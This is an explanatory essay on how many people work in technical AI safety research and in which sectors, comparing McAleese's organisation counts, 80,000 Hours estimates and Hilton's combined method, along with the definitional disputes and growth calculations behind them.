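# How many people do technical AI safety research, and in which sectors they work

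## What counts as a technical AI safety researcher

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside a model (interpretability), some test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network (dangerous-capability evaluation), and some look for training methods that make a model act as its developers intend (alignment). They work at AI companies, universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes. There is no official register of these researchers. Since about 2020 a handful of people have tried to count them, mostly in blog posts, and they admit to a good deal of guesswork.

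Estimates of the number of researchers differ widely. Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, a figure cited in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In another article, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work on the major risks from AI. The gap is partly because the larger figure also includes policy staff, and people at organisations that do not call themselves safety organisations, whom 80,000 Hours thinks McAleese missed. The rest of the gap depends on who counts as a technical safety researcher.

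Most people who count AI safety researchers want to know how neglected the field is. People in the effective altruism movement, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, call a problem neglected when few others work on it, and they take neglect as a sign that one more worker will matter more. McAleese (2022) gave this as his reason for counting in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. According to 80,000 Hours, if two problems are equally large and one gets a hundredth of the resources, extra work on that one achieves about a hundred times as much, assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. By the same reasoning, an additional researcher achieves five times as much in a field of 600 as in a field of 3,000. These results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. McAleese's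 own model of research output has no diminishing returns (twice as many researchers publish twice as many posts), though he adds that more posts need not mean faster progress. 80,000 Hours also concedes that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat harder to solve.

### Full-time equivalents and technical work

A headcount is the number of people who do any of the work, however much time they spend on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend 20 hours a week on safety count as one FTE. McAleese counts in FTEs because he wants to measure research capacity.

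A count in full-time equivalents (FTE) also excludes the time that researchers spend on work other than safety. If ten full-time researchers in a university group each divide their week evenly between safety and other machine learning, the headcount is ten and the FTE figure is five. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours revised its estimate of the field. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* explains that the revised figure includes only time spent on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Outsiders have no timesheets, so they usually have to guess the fraction from a staff page or a list of publications.

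McAleese counts both machine learning work on safety and conceptual research, such as the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, as technical. He counts governance, policy and work about the field itself, including his own post, as non-technical. Some organisations are hard to classify. His 2022 tables list OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, under both categories, each with 20 technical and 10 non-technical people. He moved GoodAI, with its ten researchers, from the non-technical table to the technical one after a reader pointed out that its research roadmap included nothing about policy. Sources also classify forecasting differently. McAleese listed Epoch AI and AI Impacts, which both study the course of AI progress, as non-technical, while 80,000 Hours lists research on scenarios of AI progress under technical approaches.

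Counting non-technical staff as technical researchers can nearly double a figure. 80,000 Hours says in its career guide that around 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control. An endnote cites McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100 people, of whom 600 are technical and 500 are non-technical. Without the non-technical people, the guide's figure would be nearer 600.

### Which harms, and whose motives

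A counter has to decide which harms the work must address. McAleese counts only work on existential risk from advanced AI and says outright that the safety of self-driving cars and the bias of AI systems fall outside his definition. Plenty of researchers would draw the boundary elsewhere. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three ideas of the field:

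- On the Safety Conception, any project that tries to prevent or lessen harm from AI belongs to the field, whether the harm is a breach of privacy or large-scale terrorism.
- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause.
- On the Engineering Conception, a project belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI: finding hazards, estimating how likely they are, and managing the risk. Tests of a model's reliability qualify. Philosophical arguments about why an AI system might seek power do not, and neither do proposals for regulation.

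Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would endorse a broad definition of the field if asked but often act on a narrower one. One of their examples is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which opens with a broad definition and then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. They defend the broad definition, the Safety Conception, because it explains why such different kinds of research belong together and because a narrower one leads funders and policymakers to overlook work on bias, misinformation and privacy that would also reduce harm.

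That argument is about how to organise a field and whom to invite to policy discussions, and one can accept it without counting researchers the same way. Someone who asks how many people are trying to prevent extinction learns little from a total that includes everyone who studies algorithmic bias. But McAleese's definition would give a uselessly small number to a government that wants to know how many experts could help it with the harms of present systems.

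People who count researchers must also decide whether to go by a researcher's motive or the content of the work. The *New 80,000 Hours estimate* covers people who work "directly" on existential risk. It excludes much wider research on safety and ethics as indirect, though its author knew that this research might also reduce the risk. David Krueger, a machine learning academic whose research group appears in McAleese's 2022 table with seven people, objected in a comment on the post that many excluded researchers do work that is "technically indistinguishable" from the work of those counted. He argued that the people counted do not know which research lowers the risk most, and that any consensus among them probably owes something to the insularity of their community. He also worried that AI researchers who were starting to take the risk seriously of their own accord would in effect be labeled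 outsiders by such a count.

Krueger seems right about measurement. If two people do the same experiment on the same model and only one of them mentions extinction, a count by motive includes only that one, even though both have the capacity to do the work. But his point about consensus is also a problem for counting by content, which requires an agreed list of topics that lower the risk. Motive also gives some indication of what people will do next, since a researcher who worries about extinction will probably change topic when a more useful one comes along, while one who came for the mathematics may not. Krueger wanted researchers to work out which kinds of work help most with existential safety and to win agreement on this well beyond their own community, but he did not propose a better count.

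### Engineers, managers and trainees

These estimates use the word "researcher" loosely. McAleese uses it for anyone who works on AI safety, including research engineers and analysts. The *New 80,000 Hours estimate* also includes engineers, but not those who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. It estimates that about 400 people do direct work and, separately, that about 800 are support staff. Its 90% interval for support staff (the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value) is 2 to 2,357, so they could be a negligible share of the field or most of it. Neither estimator says how to count a research manager who no longer runs experiments, whose role falls somewhere between the two groups.

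Estimates depend partly on whether they include trainees. 80,000 Hours left out people who were still building up skills for a later role. McAleese included many of them, grouping them with independent researchers under "Other", the largest row of his 2022 table. He put 80 of the table's 277 people in that row, but thought the row's true number could be anywhere from 15 to 150.

### Four hard cases

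A PhD student might study adversarial robustness, which is how well a model holds up when someone tampers with its inputs to force an unwanted output, without ever mentioning AI risk. McAleese's definition would exclude her. He would probably also miss her in his search, since he found people outside the listed organisations by going through contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work. For 80,000 Hours, her research is at best indirect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini name robustness among the field's technical topics, but even their preferred test is whether a project aims to reduce harm, and a student who only wants a better benchmark score might fail it. She qualifies most clearly under the Engineering Conception, which is based on method. Robustness has a large literature, so whether researchers like her are counted could change a total more than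 any dispute over job titles.

A company engineer who trains models to refuse harmful requests is even harder to classify. 80,000 Hours' list of technical safety approaches includes several methods this engineer would use. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Another is deliberative alignment, in which the developer trains a model to reason about the company's safety policies before it answers. But 80,000 Hours also notes that companies use human feedback to fine-tune most frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. The same technique makes a chatbot pleasant enough to use that people will pay for it. If applying the method is enough, a large share of the staff who turn a raw model into a product are safety researchers, but if only inventing or studying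 it counts, the number falls to a team or two, and outsiders can rarely tell exactly who belongs to them. The 2022 rule from 80,000 Hours, which looks at the main purpose of the engineer's role, would probably exclude someone who works on general product training and include someone whose whole job is training models to refuse harmful requests.

There is less doubt about counting an evaluator who tests new models for dangerous capabilities at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Both 80,000 Hours and Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat this kind of testing as safety work, and anyone who counts by organisation would include the evaluator because of the employer's stated mission. Someone who counts only work on existential risk might hesitate over some tests. For example, testing whether a model gives out instructions for a dangerous chemical concerns misuse by people, and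 a strict counter might ask how many deaths the chemical could cause before including the person who ran the test. In practice, counters do not go into that much detail and would count the evaluator as a full researcher.

The total also depends on how one counts fellows on three-month research programmes. The best-known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. A reader of McAleese's post recalled about 31 fellows and 6 mentors in the summer of 2022. A count taken on a day in July would include about 31 full-time fellows, but averaging their three months of work over a year gives about 8 FTEs. The 80,000 Hours rule on people who are still skilling up could exclude them all, although many fellows do actual research during the programme.

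### The four sectors

The simplest way to assign researchers to sectors is by employer. Companies are for-profit employers, including frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. The university sector includes doctoral students as well as staff. Nonprofits are charities and independent research organisations, and government means state agencies and institutes.

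Safety start-ups are companies by legal form, so they add to the company share, which a reader may take to mean only the large laboratories. Conjecture, which McAleese listed with ten researchers in 2022, is one example. It is better to report frontier companies separately wherever the data allow.

University centres funded by philanthropy cause a bigger problem. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford both relied heavily on donors who also funded safety nonprofits. These two centres account for 35 of the 68 researchers in the university groups listed in McAleese's 2022 table, so classifying them as nonprofits, by funding instead of employer, would cut the university figure by about half.

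People with two affiliations can be counted twice. When McAleese first posted his estimate, a reader noticed that it already included four or five of the year's leading Alignment Forum authors under their employers, so McAleese checked the authors by hand and removed the duplicates. Another reader found one policy researcher on the staff pages of two Cambridge centres. FTEs handle this well in principle, since a person's time can be split between employers. For a headcount by sector, the counter has to pick a main employer, and a university's web page may give the wrong one for a professor who spends most of the week at a company. Independent researchers have no employer, but many live on grants from nonprofits. A counter can either place them in the nonprofit sector or list them separately, as McAleese in effect did with "Other".

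## Rough estimates and the 80,000 Hours figures

The earliest figures for the size of the field are single sentences in articles, talks and social media posts. McAleese collected several in 2022 before making his own count. He lists an estimate from the news site Vox of about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020, and one from a presentation of fewer than 100 working full-time on technical alignment in 2021. He also lists two estimates from 2022 posts: 100 to 200 on the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 150 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with safety researchers. He doesn't explain how anyone reached these numbers, but all four are for nearly the same group, full-time technical workers.

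Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, did explain how he reached his estimate. In a 2022 Twitter thread, which McAleese also lists, he argued that AI safety had not become saturated. He estimated that about ten groups worked on it with about ten researchers each, for a total of 100, up from about 30 in 2017. That implies growth of about 27% a year, which would put the field at roughly 60 people in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The figures from Vox and the presentation are roughly consistent with this, but they may not be independent confirmation. McAleese describes 100 as the generally accepted order of magnitude at the time, and people who read the same forums may have been repeating it to one another.

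An estimate of ten groups of ten people leaves out anyone who works alone or in a small team. Of McAleese's 277 people, 152 are in the eleven groups in his table that have ten or more people, and the other 125 are in smaller groups, on degree or training programmes, or independent. If read strictly, the figures for full-time workers also leave out part-time researchers, whose safety hours would be included in a count of full-time equivalents.

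One figure on McAleese's list is much higher than the rest. Of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement in 2021, 450 worked on AI safety. The presentation gave fewer than 100 technical workers for the same year. Both figures could be right if most of the 450 worked on policy, ran organisations or worked on safety part-time, but McAleese does not break down the 450.

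### From 300 to 400

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety. By August 2022, it estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, and McAleese gives the 90% interval as 100 to 1,500. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the organisation's 2022 article on AI risk, made the estimate of 300 in three or four hours, drawing on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field.

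On 19 December 2022, after two days of work on a spreadsheet, Hilton replaced the 300 with 400 and narrowed the interval to between 200 and 1,000. He explains in *New 80,000 Hours estimate* that he had improved the estimate and that the number of researchers had not changed notably. Plotting the two figures as a trend would therefore wrongly suggest that the field grew by a third within a few months.

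The whole increase was in technical research, which grew from 200 people (two thirds of the 300) to 300 (three quarters of the 400). The number working on strategy, governance and advocacy stayed at 100.

When readers of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) asked how so few people could be working on the problem after ten years, Hilton replied in the comments that he was counting only work on existential safety, and that the people who do it probably all belong to the effective altruism movement. He guessed that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and he thought the proportion already working full-time on AI risk was pretty high. This reasoning is a useful check on the estimate of 300, but it holds only if hardly anyone outside the movement does relevant work. Even inside the movement,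 the 450 people on McAleese's list exceed both of Hilton's totals, although they are well within his intervals and may include people he excluded because they were still learning.

People have also dropped the figure's qualifications when repeating it. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, a forum post, describes the 400 as researchers "working directly on AI alignment", although about 100 of them did strategy, governance or advocacy.

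### How Hilton combined three estimates

Hilton estimated the size of the field in three ways, each time separating technical work from governance and strategy.

For the first estimate, Hilton went through the organisations in AI Watch and judged how many FTEs at each worked directly on existential risk. He looked at how many staff the database listed for each organisation, in total and in 2022, and how many of them were researchers. For the second, he adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which combines a list of organisations with a guess at the fraction of academic computer science that is relevant. Hilton changed that fraction to suit his own definition and added a similar estimate for academics outside computer science. For the third, he took McAleese's count by organisation and moved a few organisations between categories to make the numbers consistent with the other two estimates.

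| Approach | Technical FTEs (mean) | 90% interval | Governance FTEs (mean) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 | 51–359 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 | 48–268 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 | 110–552 | 81 | 36–193 |

He then took the geometric mean of the three figures, which is the cube root of their product. For technical work, 196 × 580 × 267 is about 30.4 million, and its cube root is about 312. The same calculation for governance gives about 107. The total is 419, which rounds to the published 400, and technical work makes up just under three quarters of it.

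Hilton does not say why he used the geometric mean instead of an ordinary average, but the usual reason applies, which is that guesses of this kind tend to be wrong by a multiple. Someone who misjudges the size of a field is likely to be out by a factor of two or three, and is about as likely to guess half the true number as double it. If one person guesses 100 and another 10,000, the ordinary average is 5,050, which the lower guess barely affects, while the geometric mean is 1,000, ten times the lower guess and a tenth of the higher. The choice matters much less with Hilton's figures, for which ordinary averages would have given 348 technical and 111 governance FTEs, or 458 in total.

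He used the same reasoning for his intervals, assuming that each estimate was approximately lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity can't fall below zero, and its range extends further above the estimate than below it. His final interval has this shape, running from 200 to 1,000 around an estimate of 400.

The separate figure for support staff has a weaker basis. Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022 for each organisation with enough data in AI Watch, then applied the average ratio to the whole field. This gave a mean estimate of 770 FTEs, which he rounded to 800. Adding these to the 400 gives about 1,200 for 2022, more than the 1,100 that 80,000 Hours later cited for 2025, even though the organisation says the field has clearly grown. Totals for different years are comparable only if they treat support staff the same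 way.

Hilton divided his totals by type of work, not by employer. He made a separate judgement for each organisation in AI Watch, so someone could in principle sort that part of his spreadsheet into companies, universities, nonprofits and government. Todd's figures, the one-line estimates and the later 80,000 Hours figures have no breakdown by employer either. Leech's approach is the only one meant to measure relevant work across academia, and its technical mean in the table is more than twice either of the others. Much of that difference presumably consists of academics whom lists of safety organisations leave out.

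### How much the three approaches overlap

Hilton's three estimates overlap a good deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. All three use lists of organisations, and any such list would include the same well-known laboratories and nonprofits. Hilton also applied his own definition of direct work to all three and adjusted McAleese's categories specifically to match the others. The agreement between AI Watch's figure of 196 and the 267 in McAleese's table is therefore partly a result of two people looking at similar staff pages.

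Leech's academic component is the main source of information that the other estimates don't already contain, and the combined estimate depends heavily on it. Without Leech, the geometric mean of the other two technical estimates is about 229, and the total, with governance, is about 340. Including Leech also explains most of the total's increase from 300 to 400. Hilton's more careful pass through AI Watch produced 196 technical FTEs, close to the 200 in his earlier estimate, and the technical figure rose to about 300 only when he included the other approaches.

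It is hard to say how much weight Leech's approach deserves. Its interval is the widest of the three, with an upper end nearly fifteen times its lower end, which is a reason to give it less weight. But the other two estimates both rely on organisation lists, so equal weighting gives that method two-thirds of the total, and this favours counting Leech's approach more heavily. Hilton's equal weighting is a defensible compromise, but someone with a higher opinion of academic safety research could reasonably get 400 or 500 technical FTEs from the same table.

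Overlap also affects the interval. If the errors in the three technical estimates were independent, they would partly cancel, and the combined 90% interval would be roughly 155 to 535. If all three shared the same error, nothing would cancel, and the interval would be roughly 100 to 820. Adding governance in the same way gives about 220 to 720 with independent errors and 150 to 1,080 with shared ones. Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 falls between these two, which seems about right for estimates that partly overlap.

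He acknowledged that the AI Watch figures would be too low if the database lacked some organisations, and too high if it counted people twice or kept people who had left the field. Missing organisations would be the more serious problem, because checking the staff numbers of the listed organisations would not correct it. McAleese's table might include some of the missing organisations, but not any that McAleese hadn't heard of either.

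Hilton hoped that his mistakes would roughly cancel, as people do with any Fermi estimate (a calculation built from several rough guesses). Mistakes about individual organisations may cancel, since counting ten people too many at one laboratory offsets counting ten too few at another. But too narrow a definition lowers every count, and missing an organisation lowers the total. Hilton tried to include uncertainty about definitions in his interval by asking himself whether the figure would be a truthful answer across a range of plausible ones. The interval of 200 to 1,000 therefore partly reflects differences in definition, and is not a statistical margin of error around one well-defined number.

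He stopped after about two days because he doubted that more work would change any decision. He argued that the difference between 300 and 400 people is proportionally large, but that a field of either size is highly neglected. This reasoning is fair for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't help much with measuring growth or comparing sectors, where an error of 100 people could reverse the conclusion.

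### The "few thousand"

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours published a new profile by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, which replaced the 2022 article (Qureshi 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*). The profile puts the field at about 300 people in 2022, cites the 2025 count of 1,100, and gives the organisation's own estimate of a few thousand.

The choice of 300 is odd, since Hilton had replaced that figure with 400 two and a half years earlier. The increase to 1,100 is a factor of 3.7 from 300, but 2.8 from 400. The new profile also describes the 300 as people working on "catastrophic risks", a looser term than the existential risks Hilton had in mind. The 1,100 comes from a different estimator using a different list, so neither factor reliably measures growth.

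80,000 Hours gives no calculation for its estimate of a few thousand. It points out that the 2025 count misses organisations without the safety label, which is a good reason to think the number is above 1,100 but doesn't show how far above. Reaching 3,000, for example, would require another 1,900 people at organisations without the label, nearly twice the number counted at organisations with it. A narrated version of the profile from October 2025 says "over 1,000" where the web page now says 1,100, but both give the same estimate of a few thousand.

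The estimate also covers more than technical safety. The profile applies it to "major AI risks" and notes that some of these people do not focus on power-seeking AI. In February 2026 Qureshi repeated it in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, applying it to the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks, or at least the most economically valuable ones). The risks that most worry 80,000 Hours include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to bioweapons, and the mistreatment of AI systems that might have welfare. The few thousand could therefore include lawyers and biosecurity specialists who do no machine learning.

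80,000 Hours does not say what fraction of the 3,000 people are technical researchers. The number would be about 1,600 using the proportions in the 2025 count, or 2,250 using Hilton's 2022 proportions. There is no particular reason to expect either, since the people missing from the count might be mostly engineers at AI companies or mostly civil servants.

The profile's estimate of a few thousand is higher than the figures in the 80,000 Hours career guide, which puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000 and says that for many other AI risks the number is "in the tens". The guide uses the 2025 count unadjusted, while the profile adds people whom 80,000 Hours believes that count missed. A handful of other risks with tens of people each would not bring 1,000 anywhere near 3,000, but some risks outside alignment and control, such as misuse, may employ far more.

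When a reader of his newsletter asked whether anyone had counted the people working on each type of risk, Todd replied that he was "pretty confident" the number for misalignment was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands, based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. That range fits both the guide's 1,000 and the profile's few thousand, and it rules out few other proposed estimates. He also mentioned that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but had not published them. Until it does, the public evidence for a few thousand is the opinion of well-informed people.

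80,000 Hours compares the estimated few thousand people working on AI risk with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental charities, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organisation. These comparisons support the general claim that few people work on AI risk, but they probably exaggerate the difference. The Nature Conservancy's total includes fundraisers and administrators, and the charity says only about 1,000 of its staff are scientists. Hilton's estimate of 400 excluded support staff, but it is unclear whether the estimate of a few thousand does too.

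Comparisons with the number of people developing AI depend even more on who is counted. In his 2022 thread, Todd compared his 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of a thousand to one. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art. The career guide uses a similarly narrow definition and gives fewer than 10,000 researchers on frontier AI and around 1,000 people in alignment and control, a ratio of at most ten to one. Its safety figure is about ten times Todd's, partly because it includes non-technical staff, and its capabilities figure is less than a tenth of his because of the narrower definition.

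## Counts made organisation by organisation

Hilton based one of his three estimates on McAleese's table of safety organisations. McAleese has made two such tables, the first in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (28 September 2022) and the second in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The first totals 277 technical FTEs, which he rounds to 300, and the second about 600. He published every row of both, so readers can check his sums and dispute individual entries, and many have done so.

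### The 2022 count

The 2022 table lists 21 named groups with 197 FTEs in total, plus the "Other" row of 80. The largest named groups are the Center for Human-Compatible AI, known as CHAI (25), DeepMind and OpenAI (20 each), and Anthropic (15). McAleese considered web pages that list an organisation's researchers the most reliable source, followed by what people at the organisation told him, then publications and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's staff counts.

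For publications, McAleese counted distinct authors. He collected the DeepMind papers that carried a safety tag and decided by hand which OpenAI publications were about safety. This method counts someone who helped with one safety paper the same as someone who works only on safety, and it misses engineers who aren't named on any paper. He combined these counts with his other sources and recorded his confidence in each row, marking only Anthropic "low" among the technical rows.

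McAleese filled the "Other" row by going through about six months of Alignment Forum authors. An older version of his table, still in the post's section on growth, lists 50 people for the Alignment Forum. The row that replaced it lists 80, even though he had by then removed the people he had counted twice.

His range for the total is 99 to 558. He gave each row a lower and an upper bound, meant as a 95% interval, and added up the bounds to get the ends of the range. The total would be as low as 99 only if he had guessed far too high on every row. If the errors in the rows were independent, one would square the distance from each row's estimate to its bound, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. One person guessed all the rows by the same method, so his errors are probably not independent, and the right range is somewhere between the two. The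 "Other" row matters most in either case, contributing more than half of the squared error in each direction.

McAleese changed several entries after readers commented. He lowered CHAI from 30 to 25 after one reader said that many people on its website do not do safety research. He also cut the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 15 to 10, and added research groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon University when a reader asked about them. Todd commented that he too had settled on 300 technical researchers, in an introduction to effective altruism, though he thought the figure was more likely too high than too low. He said his earlier figure of 100 was off the top of his head and left out the last year of growth. McAleese thought 300 was more likely too low, since he had probably missed some organisations.

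### The 2025 count

McAleese told a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that he searched for organisations for the second table with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited the organisations' websites himself to make the estimates. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data on organisations.

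For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, the research it had produced and the people associated with it. His count was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For large companies, he also read the research agendas and estimated how many people were working on them. He tried to include teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and he concedes that this leaves out staff who only sometimes work on safety, of whom there could be many. Unlike the 2022 table, the new one has no bounds or confidence column. If it were proportionally as uncertain as the old one, the range would be about 215 to 1,200.

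Different versions of the post give different totals. The original table listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Its stated total was 645, but the rows added up to 649. After a reader noticed the duplicate, McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30, leaving 69 rows that add up to 629. Three of the groups closed or stopped technical work in 2024: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Without their 25 FTEs, 604 remain at 66 active groups. McAleese's text has the correct FTE totals but still gives 70 organisations, 67 of them active, and the foot of the table still shows 70 organisations and 645 FTEs. All the calculations below use the corrected rows.

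About half of the 604 FTEs are in ten groups:

| Group | What it does | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | UK government body that evaluates models | 50 |
| Anthropic | Frontier AI company | 40 |
| METR | Nonprofit that evaluates models | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier AI company | 30 |
| Apart Research | Research hackathons and fellowships | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability start-up | 29 |
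| MATS | Research training programme | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University centre | 20 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluates models | 19 |
| Constellation | Workspace and programmes for safety researchers | 18 |

Of the 66 groups, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and those 38 have 128 FTEs in total. A bad guess about the number of FTEs at the AI Security Institute could therefore throw the total off by as much as leaving out a dozen small groups.

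McAleese also assigned each organisation to one research area. He says the three largest areas, by organisations and by FTEs, are miscellaneous technical research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability. In his rows, the order by FTEs is slightly different: 190 in miscellaneous research, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 82 in language model safety. These figures are rough because all of an organisation's researchers are counted under one area. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's are under interpretability.

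Some of the groups in the table exist mainly to help other people do research. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) lists MATS, Constellation, Apart Research, the London Initiative for AI Safety and PIBBSS, which runs an interdisciplinary fellowship, as field-building organisations. McAleese gives these five 83 technical FTEs, or 14% of his total, though in 2022 he had classed work about the field itself as non-technical. He does not say whether the 83 are staff who select fellows and run offices, or the fellows and researchers who use the desks. The staff would not belong in a count of technical researchers. The fellows and researchers would, but some of them may also be counted under another employer.

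The 2025 post also has a table of non-technical organisations, whose total rose from 86 FTEs in 2022 to about 500. (The figures in the text are 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the printed table has 45 and 489.) Much of this increase comes from counting more generously. In 2022 McAleese cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, to 4 after a reader argued that few of its staff worked on safety, but in 2025 he gave it 25. A member of the centre's staff then commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI, and that a large part of that quarter was technical evaluation, which suggests that a few people in the non-technical table belong in the technical one. The number of researchers who use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 between the two posts, which is some outside evidence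 of real growth, though researchers choose their own tags and may just have found this one more attractive.

### Where the extra researchers came from

Between the two counts, the technical total rose from 277 to 604. That looks like a field that more than doubled in three years, but the two tables cover different groups. Seventeen groups are active in both, if Vincent Conitzer's row in 2025 is taken as the successor to the Carnegie Mellon cooperation lab of 2022. They had 167 FTEs in 2022 and 223 in 2025, a rise of 34%, or about 10% a year. (With the smaller of the two original rows for Apart Research the second figure would be 203, and with the larger 233.) The rest of the difference breaks down as follows:

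| Step | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 |
| Change at the 17 groups in both tables | +56 |
| Four groups that closed or are missing in 2025 | −30 |
| "Other" row, which the 2025 table does not have | −80 |
| 20 groups dated 2022 or earlier that the first table did not name | +143 |
| 29 groups dated 2023 to 2025 | +238 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 |

Almost all of the growth at the 17 groups was at two of them. Anthropic went from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30. The total for the other fifteen rose only from 148 to 153, although some of them changed a lot. David Krueger's research group went from 7 to 15 and DeepMind from 20 to 30, while OpenAI fell from 20 to 15 and CHAI from 25 to 10.

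Some of these changes are probably errors. A CHAI researcher commented that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs in 2025, so at least part of the fall from 25 to 10 comes from McAleese guessing high one year and low the other. With errors that large, it's not safe to conclude that any single group of ten people grew or shrank.

The 29 newest groups are the best evidence that the field really grew. Five of them have 144 of the 238 FTEs: the AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research, and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding models. The AI Security Institute, a 50-person government body, didn't exist in 2022, so the count that year could not have overlooked it. The founding dates are not perfect, though. McAleese dates the Prague group to 2023, but it is in his 2022 table (it is one of the 17 here).

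The 20 older groups are harder to interpret. They include MATS, Constellation, the Stanford centre, and several university groups, such as David Bau's interpretability group (12 FTEs). Some of their members were probably in the "Other" row in 2022, since McAleese put MATS fellows and doctoral students there. He had not found others, or had not thought of them as safety researchers. So the 143 may partly reflect growth, partly the relabelling of the 80 people in "Other", and partly people who were already doing the work in 2022 but whom he didn't count.

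The 2025 count also has no "Other" row, which affects the comparison. It gives only two people rows of their own, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and omits everyone else who works independently or studies in an unlisted group. Comparing only the named groups (197 people before and 604 in 2025) would overstate the growth, because several groups named in 2025 include people previously counted only under "Other".

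McAleese also seems to have widened his definition. In 2022 he counted only work on existential risk. When a reader asked in 2025 whether the new table was limited to misalignment (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend), he replied that it covered a range of risks, including misuse, as well as work on jailbreaks and robustness. The five groups he classes under AI security have a total of only 21 FTEs, so that category accounts for little of the increase. It is harder to tell how many people at the university groups would have met the 2022 definition.

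### How fast the field has grown

McAleese fitted growth curves to both tables. The 2022 curve for researchers rises by 28% a year and the 2025 curve by 21%. Growth between the two totals, from 277 to 604 over three years, is about 30% a year, or 26% using the rounded figures of 300 and 600.

The drop from 28% to 21% is not evidence of a slowdown, because McAleese fitted the two curves to different data and had to assume most of it. He knew when each group began and roughly how many people worked there at the time of writing, but he had no staff numbers for the years between. In 2022 he assumed that each group had grown linearly from nothing, or from one person, to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each group had had its current number of staff since it began.

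The second assumption, that staffing stayed constant, makes the estimates for early years too high. DeepMind began in 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the 2025 table, so it contributes 30 to every year from 2010 onwards. The estimate for 2015 is 56 FTEs: 30 at DeepMind, 10 each at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, 5 at GoodAI, and 1 for Yampolskiy. A reader who was in the field then, whom McAleese calls Daniel, would have guessed at most 30 people. McAleese agreed that the number was too high and attributed the error to this assumption.

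He suggested that it might be more realistic to start each group at one person and add staff steadily. A group that began in year *f* and has *N* people in 2025 would then have

1 + (*N* − 1) × (*t* − *f*) / (2025 − *f*)

people in year *t*. For DeepMind in 2015, that is 1 + 29 × 5/15, or about 11 people instead of 30. For all the groups that existed in 2015, the total is about 25, which fits Daniel's memory well.

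Unfortunately, this version does badly for more recent years. McAleese's own count from 2022 provides a check, because he made it at the time:

| Method | FTEs in 2022 | Yearly growth to 604 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 table, constant staff | 386 | 16% |
| 2022 table, counted at the time | 277 | 30% |
| 2025 table, steady growth from one person | 158 | 56% |

Assuming steady growth gives an estimate of only one person each at the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research and Conjecture in 2022, the year they began, but McAleese had counted ten at each that year. He says the assumption fails for organisations that grow quickly and then stay the same size. New safety groups often seem to do this, while DeepMind's safety staff apparently grew over many years, so no single rule will suit both. The 30% in the middle row is the best of the three rates because it does not depend on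 either assumption, though it is still affected by the differences between the lists.

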